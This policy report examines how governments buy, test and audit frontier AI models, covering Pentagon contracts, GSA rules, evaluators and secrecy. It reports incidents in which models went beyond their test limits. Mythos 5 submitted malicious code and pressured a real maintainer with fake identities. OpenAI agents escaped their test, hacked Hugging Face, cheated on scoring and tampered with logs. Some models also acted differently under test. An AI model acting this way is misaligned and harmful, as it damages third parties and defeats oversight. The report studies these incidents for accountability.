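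Anthropic could still ask its customer or its business partners, but asking proved risky. In his memorandum, Michael complained that Anthropic's leaders had "questioned the use of their technology" during active military operations. He later explained that an unnamed executive had made a comment to another software supplier. The record does not show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job or that the operation was lawful. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object. Other vendors that want to keep their contracts now have a reason not to ask such questions.

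OpenAI describes a different arrangement, in which it runs its own safety software around the model in the cloud, including classifiers, programs that sort requests and flag suspicious ones. OpenAI says this design "will enable us to independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". If it works as described, OpenAI can see more than Anthropic could. But OpenAI made this claim the day after signing, before it had deployed the system on classified networks.

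Classifiers also have trouble enforcing limits that depend on facts outside the request. Suppose an analyst uploads a list of 5,000 phones and asks which were at a certain address twice in a week. The request would be the same whether the phones belonged to foreign soldiers or to Americans. To tell the difference, OpenAI's staff would need to know where the list came from, and the published extracts contain no statement that they can find out.

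"Independently" here means that OpenAI can check without relying on the Pentagon's word, and does not imply a check by anyone outside OpenAI. OpenAI would be judging a customer it wants to keep, and an employee with a clearance who discovered a violation in a classified system could not simply tell the public.

OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. Trope points out that ordinary defence contracts require a company to keep working while a dispute is pending. Those rules do not govern every prototype agreement, so they may not bind OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in March that Hegseth would have the final say over how the Pentagon used the technology, according to a CNBC report cited by The Intercept.

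Amodei's ignorance shows that a vendor may not know how its model is used. It does not disprove OpenAI's claim, because the two companies deliver their models differently. Axon and Flock held records that outsiders wanted from the police. But with Claude Gov, the Pentagon's systems recorded the risk scores, which Anthropic could not access, so an auditor who examined only Anthropic would learn very little about how the armed forces had used Claude.

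### The General Services Administration's contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs purchasing contracts that agencies across the federal government use, so a single clause in those contracts can bind many AI vendors. GSA published its first draft of an AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March, revised it in June and released the final text in October. The final clause, which the law firm Wiley summarised in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, took effect on 19 October. It applies when the government buys a product in which a large language model is a material feature and the model handles government data.

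The data rules favour the agencies. According to PubKGroup's summary, the June version gave the government ownership of its data and any custom development, and barred vendors from training models on the data or using it commercially. The final version adds a category called "Government Usage Context", which covers records produced by the government's use of the model if they reveal how the government works or support an inference about its nonpublic activities. This applies the jigsaw argument to a purchasing contract. For example, the category might cover a log showing a sudden rise in questions about one country.

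Under the clause, the contractor makes its disclosures to the agency. It must tell the government's contracting officer about a material violation within 72 hours. It must also document how it chose and supervised its subcontractors, and collect attestations from them. An attestation is a subcontractor's own statement that it complies, so it is weaker evidence than an inspection. If compliance depends on how the agency sets up the model, the contractor must also supply guidance, documentation and the technical means to comply.

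These records could help an inspector general, who can demand them from the agency. A reporter would have to request them under FOIA, and the vendor could object that they are confidential. None of these duties gives an independent auditor a right to examine the model or the records of its use.

The drafts addressed testing mainly through "unbiased AI principles". LexBlog's outline of the March draft lists requirements for performance, evaluation and remedies under that heading and calls them ambiguous. In August, companies were still complaining that the term was vague. A test of neutrality would not measure how often a model makes factual errors or helps with a prohibited task.

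*Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that the June version of the GSA AI clause had received more than 75 comments by the August deadline. Many were about who should be responsible. Palantir, which offers other companies' models on its platform, said it was irrational to hold it responsible for models it does not control. Nvidia objected to putting duties on the publisher of an open model, which anyone can download, because the publisher may never receive government data.

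Both objections are reasonable, but accepting both could leave nobody responsible. Each party could instead be responsible for what it controls, the platform for its logs and settings and the developer for the model's known faults. The final clause moves slightly toward Nvidia's position, since contractors no longer have to pass on the requirements about origin, ownership and foreign control to suppliers of certain open models.

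The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement is an association whose members make a significant share of sales under GSA contracts. Its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) said that contractors generally could not guarantee a model's neutrality, disclose its intermediate steps in the detail required, or stop commercial providers from having people review content.

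Keeping a vendor's staff from reading an agency's requests protects the agency's data, but it also prevents the vendor from noticing misuse. One solution would be to let an inspector general, or an outside auditor with the right clearance, read the requests instead.

Where it applies, the clause would override any conflicting vendor policies and terms of service, including usage limits like Anthropic's. Palantir urged GSA to withdraw the proposal, arguing that the agency had no authority to make such a rule for the whole government. Some companies warned that they might sell to agencies without going through GSA. The Pentagon can already buy this way, since its own AI office awarded Anthropic's 2025 agreement.

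GSA adopted the clause as a "class deviation", which allowed it to act before completing a formal rulemaking. The rulemaking is still to come, so GSA could add a right to an independent audit then.

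## Who can test frontier models used by governments, and on what terms?

Outside examiners can test frontier models mostly because the developers let them, and most of these arrangements cover new models before release. Outsiders have far fewer ways to check what an army or intelligence agency does with a model afterwards.

### Testing a model and auditing its use

A pre-release test examines what a model can do and how it behaves, such as whether it can break into a computer network. An audit of a deployed system has to establish which version the agency runs, which filters and tools surround it, who uses it and for what. A good result on the test doesn't guarantee a good result on the audit. For example, New Jersey's breath-testing devices passed a long court review, but a police sergeant later skipped a step in calibrating them.

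Outside tests reveal less about government use because government customers may get a version that the public does not. A test of the public Claude could not show how often Claude Gov refused requests, and even a thorough test of Claude Gov could not show what officers had used it for.

### What each kind of access reveals

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to a model into three levels. With **black-box** access, an examiner types requests and reads the answers, and sometimes also the reasoning the model writes before answering. **Grey-box** access adds some internal data, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. **White-box** access lets the examiner inspect the model's internal workings and train it further.

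Examiners can learn a lot from queries alone, especially if the developer supplies a version of the model without refusals or filters. But the model may fail at a dangerous task only because the examiner asked in the wrong way. White-box access reduces the risk of missing an ability, because the examiner can train the model on similar tasks and see whether the ability appears. Charnock and colleagues argue that examiners also need documents about the training data, the safeguards and the developer's own tests, and enough time to use them. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to examine Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

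A short examination can miss a fault because models behave differently from one run to the next. When the UK institute tested Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026, the model went beyond the limits of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs. If every run had the same independent chance of going wrong, an examiner with time for only five runs would have had a (34/43)⁵, or about 31 per cent, chance of missing the problem. The real runs were not fully independent, since some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

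Usage logs and contracts contain evidence about the customer, which no amount of testing the model can supply.

| Access | What an examiner can learn | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | What the model does when asked, and how easily users get past its safeguards | Rare failures, abilities the examiner did not draw out, real use |
| Model internals | Concealed abilities and some of the causes of a failure | Real use |
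| Developer's documents | Training data, safeguards, earlier test results | Anything the developer left out |
| Usage logs | Which version people used, what they asked and what it answered | Where their data came from, and what they did with the answer |
| Contract | Permitted uses and who is supposed to check them | Whether anyone complied |

### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. American developers give it access to their models under voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI first signed theirs in 2024. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and it had renegotiated the older two to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward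 safety* (2026). These three companies agreed to supply models with few or no guardrails. It is unclear from the public announcements whether a developer may review or block a report about its own model.

The US AI Safety Institute (CAISI's predecessor) and its British counterpart published joint tests of one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model in late 2024. CAISI later published critical evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It did not need DeepSeek's permission, because anyone can download those models.

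In June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reports. Gizmodo, summarising that article, named the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials and said that CAISI was expected to continue testing internally. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers and that the DeepSeek reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

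In August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked the Commerce Department to justify blocking the reports. His letter quoted CAISI and the UK institute's preliminary evaluation of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose guardrails had not stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

Findings can go unpublished even when the developer cooperates. CAISI is independent of the companies it tests, but it answers to an administration that also buys their models.

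### The UK institute's report on Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute is a research body within the British government, and developers give it access voluntarily. It publishes surveys of the field, such as the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and sometimes detailed studies of a named model. Its most damaging published finding about an American model came from a test that went wrong.

UK AISI had asked several models to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. It left the internet connected and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to see the most the models could do. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

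In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

The institute also described its own mistakes. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, had not reconsidered open internet access as models improved, and had misconfigured the instructions in some runs. In those runs, the model had reason to think it could not solve the task within the intended limits. But Mythos 5 also misbehaved in some runs with the correct instructions.

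In October the institute published a fuller study of why the model had done it, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recreated the attack without an internet connection. A model on a long task periodically writes a summary of its work, which replaces the full record in its memory. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model carry on with the task and, separately, asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

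After an average of about four of the 16 additions, Mythos 5 would usually say, when asked, that an attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. Yet it still attacked in every run with all 16 in place. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would cause real harm. The exception was Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, perhaps partly because it more often suspected it was being tested.

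An examiner who had only asked Mythos 5 whether such an attack was acceptable would have been reassured. The researchers found the problem because they could watch the model work and read its unedited reasoning, which often contained weak arguments that its targets were simulated. One treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files.

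The finding is limited because the follow-up runs were simulations and the gap between what models said and what they did depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw a clear gap in three models. They left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it too often recognised the simulation.

Anthropic knew the findings before publication because researchers on both sides shared and discussed results as they worked. A small group at each organisation could read the complete transcripts, and a larger group saw versions with sensitive details removed. Anthropic published its own account on the same day as the study. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledged that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations. The institute is also giving the transcripts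 to METR, a non-profit evaluator, for an independent review, which is a sensible precaution because the institute was investigating an accident in its own laboratory.

A government examiner can therefore publish an unflattering report about a named model and continue to work with its developer. But this case may be unusual. The model had approached real people on a public website run by GitHub, and the institute had to tell GitHub and the people affected, so the episode would have been hard to keep quiet. There would be much less pressure to publish an equally worrying result from a sealed test.

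### Private evaluators

Developers choose which private evaluators to invite and set the terms by contract. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for stronger outside checks, finds that most third-party assessments rely on public information and products. When an assessment uses confidential information, the developer can substantially influence its timing, scope and publication.

METR disclosed one such condition in its August 2025 report on GPT-5. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to review and approve the text. This requirement doesn't prove that OpenAI removed anything, but readers cannot tell what METR would have written without it.

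Private firms also build tests that developers run on their own models. Anthropic traced four incidents in which Claude reached real systems to cybersecurity tests built by a single evaluation partner. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it. The public learned of the firm's error from Anthropic. An outsider with access to one test could not have searched for other cases as Anthropic did, by having Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that an automated scan had flagged. The review found none as serious.

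### Military testers

The Pentagon doesn't need a developer's permission to examine how its own staff use a model. It can also require tests as a condition of purchase, as it did when it vetted Anthropic for 18 months. The public has seen very little of the results, and the government blacked out the testing section of OpenAI's contract for classified networks.

Since June 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Pentagon, has also played a central part in testing models before release. Its director uses a secret test of the models' hacking abilities to decide which ones need special handling. The government can share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but has no duty to publish them.

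| Examiner | Who grants access | Does the developer see findings first? | What the public has seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Developers, by voluntary agreement; nobody for downloadable models | Unclear from the announcements | Joint tests from 2024 and reports on Chinese models; reportedly told to stop publishing in June 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Developers, voluntarily | Yes, in the Mythos 5 case | Trend surveys and named studies, including the Mythos 5 reports |
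| Private evaluators | Developers, by contract | Sometimes, with a right of approval | Selected reports |
| Military testers | The Pentagon and NSA, often with the developer's help | Possibly, at the government's discretion | Almost nothing |

### The June 2026 order and the framework nobody can read

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up two things. One was the classified test, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The other was a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

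- ask the government whether a model in development is covered
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, subject to nondisclosure and security terms
- work with the government to choose the partners who get early access

The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for new models. It also gives nobody a right to enforce its terms in court.

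Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models, which did not return until 1 July. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and it received approval for a broad launch in early July. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps add up to a licensing system. Conner adds in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, that it is still unclear which models the framework covers, who can read it and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

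Even if an order disclaims licensing, a company that has watched a rival lose its best products will find it hard to refuse a government request. An implied threat is not a legal requirement, though, and the government has not said it would punish developers that decline to take part. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but its main objection is that no outsider can check whether it was. An administration could in theory give early access to one political party's committee and deny it to the other's.

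The White House finished the framework around 1 August and showed it to selected companies at staff-level meetings on 4 August. It did not plan to release the document, and companies outside the process would not get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that, according to people briefed on the meetings, the framework applied only to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national-security risks but did not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Fortune, 2026).

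Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework under FOIA on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains that the group also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) reported in mid-September that the government had sent 132 pages, though he judged that they revealed the framework only "very partly".

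The two sides then narrowed the request to four categories of records. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, despite what The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes as an agreement reached in September. In a FOIA lawsuit, an agency normally has to list what it is withholding and why. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list:

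| Withheld records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---:|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1 (classified), 3 (barred by another law), 5 (internal advice and privileged communications) |
| Draft executive order discussing legal authority, 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 (confidential business information) |

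The government has a good argument for keeping the test secret. A developer who knew the questions could train a model to fail them, and an adversary would learn which abilities worry the NSA. The order classifies the test and the threshold for these or similar reasons. But Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the order does not classify the framework. The government could publish the procedure for submitting a model, the length of the review and the grounds for choosing partners without revealing any of the questions.

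Exemption 5 suits a draft containing lawyers' advice but is harder to apply to a finished policy that companies are following, although the privilege for presidential communications can cover final documents. The government relies on Exemption 4 to withhold the partners' names because it took them from developers' confidential customer lists. A customer list is plainly commercial, so this claim is stronger than the Bureau of Prisons' claim for concealing its drug suppliers. But the public interest is mostly in whom the government cleared for early access, which is a government decision. As of early November, no court appeared to have ruled on any of these claims.

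Releasing all 60 pages would not reveal how the testing agencies later use a model themselves, because the framework concerns assessing a model's capabilities before release.

### What European law requires and exempts

The EU AI Act gives a regulator stronger powers than any American statute. The European Commission can demand documents about a general-purpose model, evaluate it or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the source code. Article 78 requires officials and experts to protect the trade secrets and source code they receive. A developer cannot easily use secrecy to keep the regulator out, but the public may see little of what it finds.

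The Act also creates a public database of high-risk systems, but entries for policing, migration and border control contain less information and go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. A journalist therefore cannot use the database to find out which face-recognition product a police force has registered.

Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whoever supplies them. If a developer sells a model to the public and a modified version to a defence ministry for military use only, the Commission can examine the public model but has no authority over the ministry's version.

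A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet their duties under the Act. It calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access to the most capable models but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues suggest that queries and minimal information might be enough for a minor update, but that evaluators need full internal access when a model's abilities jump suddenly. Without a standard like this, a developer could offer the least access in every case and call it appropriate.

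### California, New York and whistleblowers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. Developers must disclose in the report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but the law does not require them to use any. They may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and must keep the unredacted text for five years.

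That is better than an unexplained redaction, and the five-year rule preserves evidence for a later investigation. But the developer first decides what to hide. California also exempts developers' reports of serious safety incidents from its public-records law, so a journalist who learns of an incident cannot use that law to get the report.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, resembles California's law. Both let developers redact what they publish, but New York requires them to report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days.

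Both laws concern developers, and neither lets outsiders examine how a government agency uses a model. SB 53 excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. Congress could replace such laws. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI has proposed a federal statute that would adopt the main provisions of the California, New York and Illinois measures and override state laws.

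When outsiders have no access, an employee may be the only person who can reveal a problem. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing staff who work on serious safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger, or a violation of the act, to state or federal authorities or to a responsible manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. A catastrophic danger must be on a huge scale, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from one incident. An engineer who discovered that an agency was unlawfully tracking a few hundred people would probably have to rely on California's older protection for employees who report lawbreaking. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. In Europe, the EU's general whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act.

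Federal law protects defence contractors' employees who report serious wrongdoing to an inspector general, a member of Congress or certain other officials. It does not entitle them to give classified information to a newspaper. An OpenAI engineer with a security clearance could lawfully report misuse of a model to one of these officials, but the public might never hear of it.

### Proposals for independent audits

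*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that independent auditors use confidential information to verify developers' safety and security claims, and keep doing so after a model's release. Because they would examine the organisation as well as its models, auditors would find things that a week of queries cannot reveal, such as a safeguard that the company announced and later switched off. But to examine military use, they would also need security clearances and the Pentagon's logs.

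The security objection is serious. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, that knowledge of the filters could help an attacker get past them, and that an examiner could misuse a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. An examiner who works with several companies might also carry one company's methods to another, a worry that DNA-software makers raised about defence experts. The July incident shows that honest auditors can also create danger, because the model targeted strangers after capable, well-intentioned examiners switched off its safeguards.

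These risks can justify strict conditions on testing. Examiners can work through a controlled interface without access to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. They can use accounts that expire automatically, or read sensitive documents in a supervised room, as auditors in other industries already do. Secure computing methods that let examiners run tests without seeing the underlying secrets are less ready, because they are still slow and awkward for very large models. The UK institute's remedies were tighter internet controls and monitoring that can block a model during a test.

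Deeper audits also take up developers' staff time and can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest a dedicated contact at the company and standard terms, so that the parties don't have to negotiate each time. They infer that the benefits may outweigh the burdens, because companies are willing to accept voluntary assessments. That is weak evidence for deeper access, because a company can accept the assessments it finds easy and decline the rest.

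Who pays for an audit also affects its independence. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts for *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, with funding from Google. That funding doesn't make their work wrong, and they state that their views are their own. But an auditor who depends on a developer for the next contract has a reason to be lenient, as does a government laboratory that needs the developer to renew a voluntary agreement. That dependence would weaken if a public body collected a fee from all large developers and distributed the money. The fee would not help with classified uses, where the agency under examination would also decide who gets a clearance.

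## What does the surveillance record predict for audits of frontier AI?

Frontier models reach governments much as surveillance tools do. A private company supplies the system, the contract limits what each side may reveal, and the people affected usually see neither the system nor the contract. But unlike a cell-site simulator, which does one job, a frontier model does many, so learning that an agency has a model reveals little about how the agency uses it. Most frontier models also have a public version that anyone can try, which the Hailstorm cell-site simulator did not.

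### The "double black box"

Unlike a county sheriff, a defence ministry can classify information. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, the law professor Ashley Deeks argues that governments using AI for secret decisions work inside two black boxes. The outer box is classification, which shuts out the public and leaves it dependent on people with access, such as congressional committees, judges, government lawyers and inspectors general. The inner box is the AI system, because its users and even its programmers generally cannot see how it reached a recommendation.

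Deeks argues that government secrecy and the opacity of AI make each other worse. Secrecy is easier to accept if a lawyer or legislator with clearance can ask officials for their reasons, but officials who relied on a model may be able to give little beyond its output. *Losing public law values*, a Miller Center excerpt from her 2025 book, describes government lawyers trying to decide whether an operation is legal. They may be unable to trace the data that a contractor used to train the software, so they cannot tell whether the government collected any of it unlawfully. After a secret drone strike, outsiders already struggle to learn whether the military or the CIA was responsible. With AI, the fault could also lie with whoever built or trained the system, a problem Deeks calls "double unaccountability".

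Officials have made such mistakes with simpler technology. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence once misunderstood how the NSA's surveillance tools worked and described them incorrectly to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears surveillance requests in secret.

Deeks's argument is strongest for individual decisions, because an average error rate does not explain why a model wrongly picked out a particular person as a target. It is weaker for judging a system as a whole. New York's comptroller assessed ShotSpotter from police records without seeing its software, and an auditor with clearance and usage logs could similarly assess a model that nobody can explain. Classification is a bigger obstacle to that kind of audit than the difficulty of explaining the model.

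Deeks wants Congress to require reports on high-risk national-security AI, as it does for covert action. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, objects that such rules are designed for separate events that officials can report, whereas a battlefield AI system may run all day.

### Five predictions

Past disputes are a weak basis for forecasting because the known cases are not a random sample. An agency that hands over a contract on request rarely makes the news, so the known cases cannot show how common a pattern is. Dozens of the FBI's agreements also came from one template, so they count as little more than one case.

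The percentages below are therefore judgements, not calculated rates. Each is the chance that the prediction will still look right at the end of 2028. A fault counts as consequential if it changed a result that someone relied on, broke a rule, or made the operator change the system.

| Prediction | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---:|---|
| The terms that bind military and intelligence use stay hidden until someone sues or leaks them | 85% | Two major developers publish their classified-network contracts, minus operational details, without a lawsuit or leak |
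| Exposure moves secrecy to a new contract or tool | 60% | After an exposure, agencies usually publish the replacement contract or rules in full |
| Examiners whom a developer invites get narrower access than the law can compel | 75% | Developers routinely let invited examiners choose the period, models and records, and regulators using legal powers get no more |
| Examiners with deep access find consequential faults | 90% | Examiners publish in-depth reviews of at least five systems chosen at random, and most find no such fault |
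| Classified uses escape the scrutiny that defendants brought to police tools | 85% | Judges in several cases let defence experts examine a frontier model's part in a classified operation |

### The binding terms stay hidden until someone sues

The full text of the FBI's simulator agreement came out only after the NYCLU sued a sheriff's office. Delaware's police found their agreement with Harris only after a court told them to search again. The Pentagon's AI contracts have also been hard to obtain. Early in 2026 the department announced that new contracts would permit "any lawful use" but, as LexBlog noted, did not release the wording. The Intercept had to sue for the contracts it obtained.

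Even a lawsuit may not be enough to obtain the White House framework for testing new models. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) quotes an unnamed official who said in August that the framework was unclassified, but added "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The government later withheld the framework, citing classification as one reason.

Legislators may know no more than the public. In July the White House announced GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies share information about software vulnerabilities. The White House did not name the participating companies or publish their terms. According to the complaint, the clearinghouse depends on a law that shields companies from liability when they share such information. That law was due to expire on 30 September, so Congress had to consider extending it without seeing the terms.

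The main difference between frontier developers and surveillance vendors is that frontier developers are famous and compete for public trust. Harris had little reason to explain itself to the public, but OpenAI published parts of its Pentagon agreement within a day. Those parts left out the section on oversight, and even published terms can leave the actual limits on surveillance unclear. One passage prohibits "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense* infers from the Pentagon's position that the government considers domestic mass surveillance legal in some circumstances. If so, the limit depends on how government lawyers interpret the law, and their opinions may be secret.

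The General Services Administration's AI clause is already an exception, because the agency published a draft and took comments. The prediction therefore applies to terms that an agency negotiates with a particular vendor, not to standard clauses.

### Exposure moves the secrecy elsewhere

After its nondisclosure agreements for cell-site simulators became public, the FBI apparently dropped them for police who bought a device but kept similar terms for police who borrowed one. Within months of ending New Orleans's agreement with Palantir, the mayor's staff were quietly developing another tool to identify high-risk residents.

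The evidence for frontier AI is thinner. In June 2026 officials reportedly told the Commerce Department's testing centre to stop publishing its reports, and the NSA took on a central part in testing the same month. By December, VandeHei (2026) was comparing the agency's role to "a secret regulatory regime" in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. But nobody has shown that an exposure caused this shift. The blacked-out section on "mission models" in OpenAI's later contract doesn't show this either, because the government released that contract in the same lawsuit as the earlier version.

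With frontier AI, secrecy can also shift to a new model and contract without anyone intending it. Vincent reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told reporters the department wants several models because the leading company changes every month, or perhaps every week. By the time a judge orders an agency to release a contract, the agency may be using a different model under a different contract. Police simulators changed more slowly, so an agreement from 2012 was still informative in 2015.

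On the other hand, only a few companies make frontier models, so a reporter at least knows which contracts to request next. The confidence is only 60 per cent because so little of the 2026 evidence shows secrecy changing in response to exposure.

### Invited examiners get narrower access

The makers of TrueAllele offered Corey Pickett's expert access to their code, but on terms so strict that an appeals court told the trial judge to write new ones.

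The best recent comparison is an investigation that OpenAI invited. In July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI test escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to examine what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, state that they worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI limited them to events between 7 and 13 July, although OpenAI's own report also covered events before and after the attack.

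METR has since said that a thorough investigation would require the ability to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. *Frontier AI Auditing* ranks audits on four levels, with auditors taking less on trust at each higher level, and places the best current practice on the lowest. It also finds that developers usually grant access to confidential information through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Outsiders may therefore be unable to find out what an auditor agreed not to examine.

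Invited examiners can still be faster and more open than experts who get access through a court. METR and Redwood published a 91-page report within about six weeks of the attack. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report noted it. A protective order can delay publication for much longer, as with New York's DNA program, and a court can set a narrow scope, as it did for the Alcotest review.

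The surveillance record predicts more about who will choose what examiners look at, and how deeply, than about how much they can publish. The European Commission could test this prediction well by using its powers under the AI Act to investigate an incident that a developer's invited examiners had already reviewed.

### Examiners find consequential faults

Outside examiners found a memory error in the Alcotest and an undisclosed rule in New York's DNA program. In the Hugging Face case, they found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack, where earlier accounts had suggested one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Some 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised.

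Greenblatt (2026), in a blog post with the same title as the report, adds that the agents needed only four hours to find a way to cheat on every task in their hacking test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheats.

These findings support the prediction less strongly than they seem to. OpenAI had disclosed the message board three weeks earlier, and it invited the examiners because something had already gone badly wrong.

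Frontier models differ from surveillance tools in two ways, one that makes faults easier to find and one that makes them harder to find. A general-purpose model does so many things that a patient examiner will almost certainly find a fault in one of them, which is why the confidence is so high. But a model can also hide its faults. Some models, unlike a breath tester, act differently when they suspect a test. Greenblatt reports that the agents even tried to tamper with logs, which an auditor would rely on.

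The prediction is also more likely to hold for audits of models than for audits of the agencies that use them. If a department uses a model mainly to draft memos and follows its own rules, someone auditing that use may find few problems.

### Classified uses have no defendant

Much of what the public knows about police technology came from defendants such as Kerron Andrews, whose lawyer kept asking how officers had found him. A military operation abroad usually has no defendant. No trial followed the strike on the school in Minab, so no lawyer could demand to know in court whether software had helped choose the target. Deeks adds that national-security cases rarely reach a court, and that judges tend to defer to the government when they do.

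Lawsuits and court opinions can sometimes supply the missing information. Anthropic's lawsuit revealed that the company could not see how the military used Claude Gov. Patel notes that Congress has required officials to review important opinions of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for release. The published opinions have shown how some surveillance programmes worked and whether agencies followed the rules, even though officials usually redact parts of them. Such opinions would not reveal how a commander chose a target for an air strike.

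Some classified work does lead to an American prosecution, where the Classified Information Procedures Act gives the judge power over the evidence. The prediction is most likely to fail in these cases. But the defendant has to know that there is evidence to ask for. If the police use parallel construction to conceal an intelligence agency's tip, the model may never appear in the case file.

### Reasons to expect more openness

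**Anyone can test the public version of a model.** Thousands of researchers can look for faults in it without the developer's permission. IPVM, by contrast, could not buy a Flock camera to test. If a government version comes from the same underlying model, an ability or factual error that researchers find in the public version is likely to exist in the government version too.

A public model's refusals may not carry over to the version a government uses. The Intercept found that the consumer version of ChatGPT declines to help rank targets for drone strikes. A version tuned for the military might comply. The software around the model can also differ between public and government versions. One official told Vincent that users of the Pentagon's unclassified portal could not build agents on it, so a test of public agents could overstate the danger on that portal.

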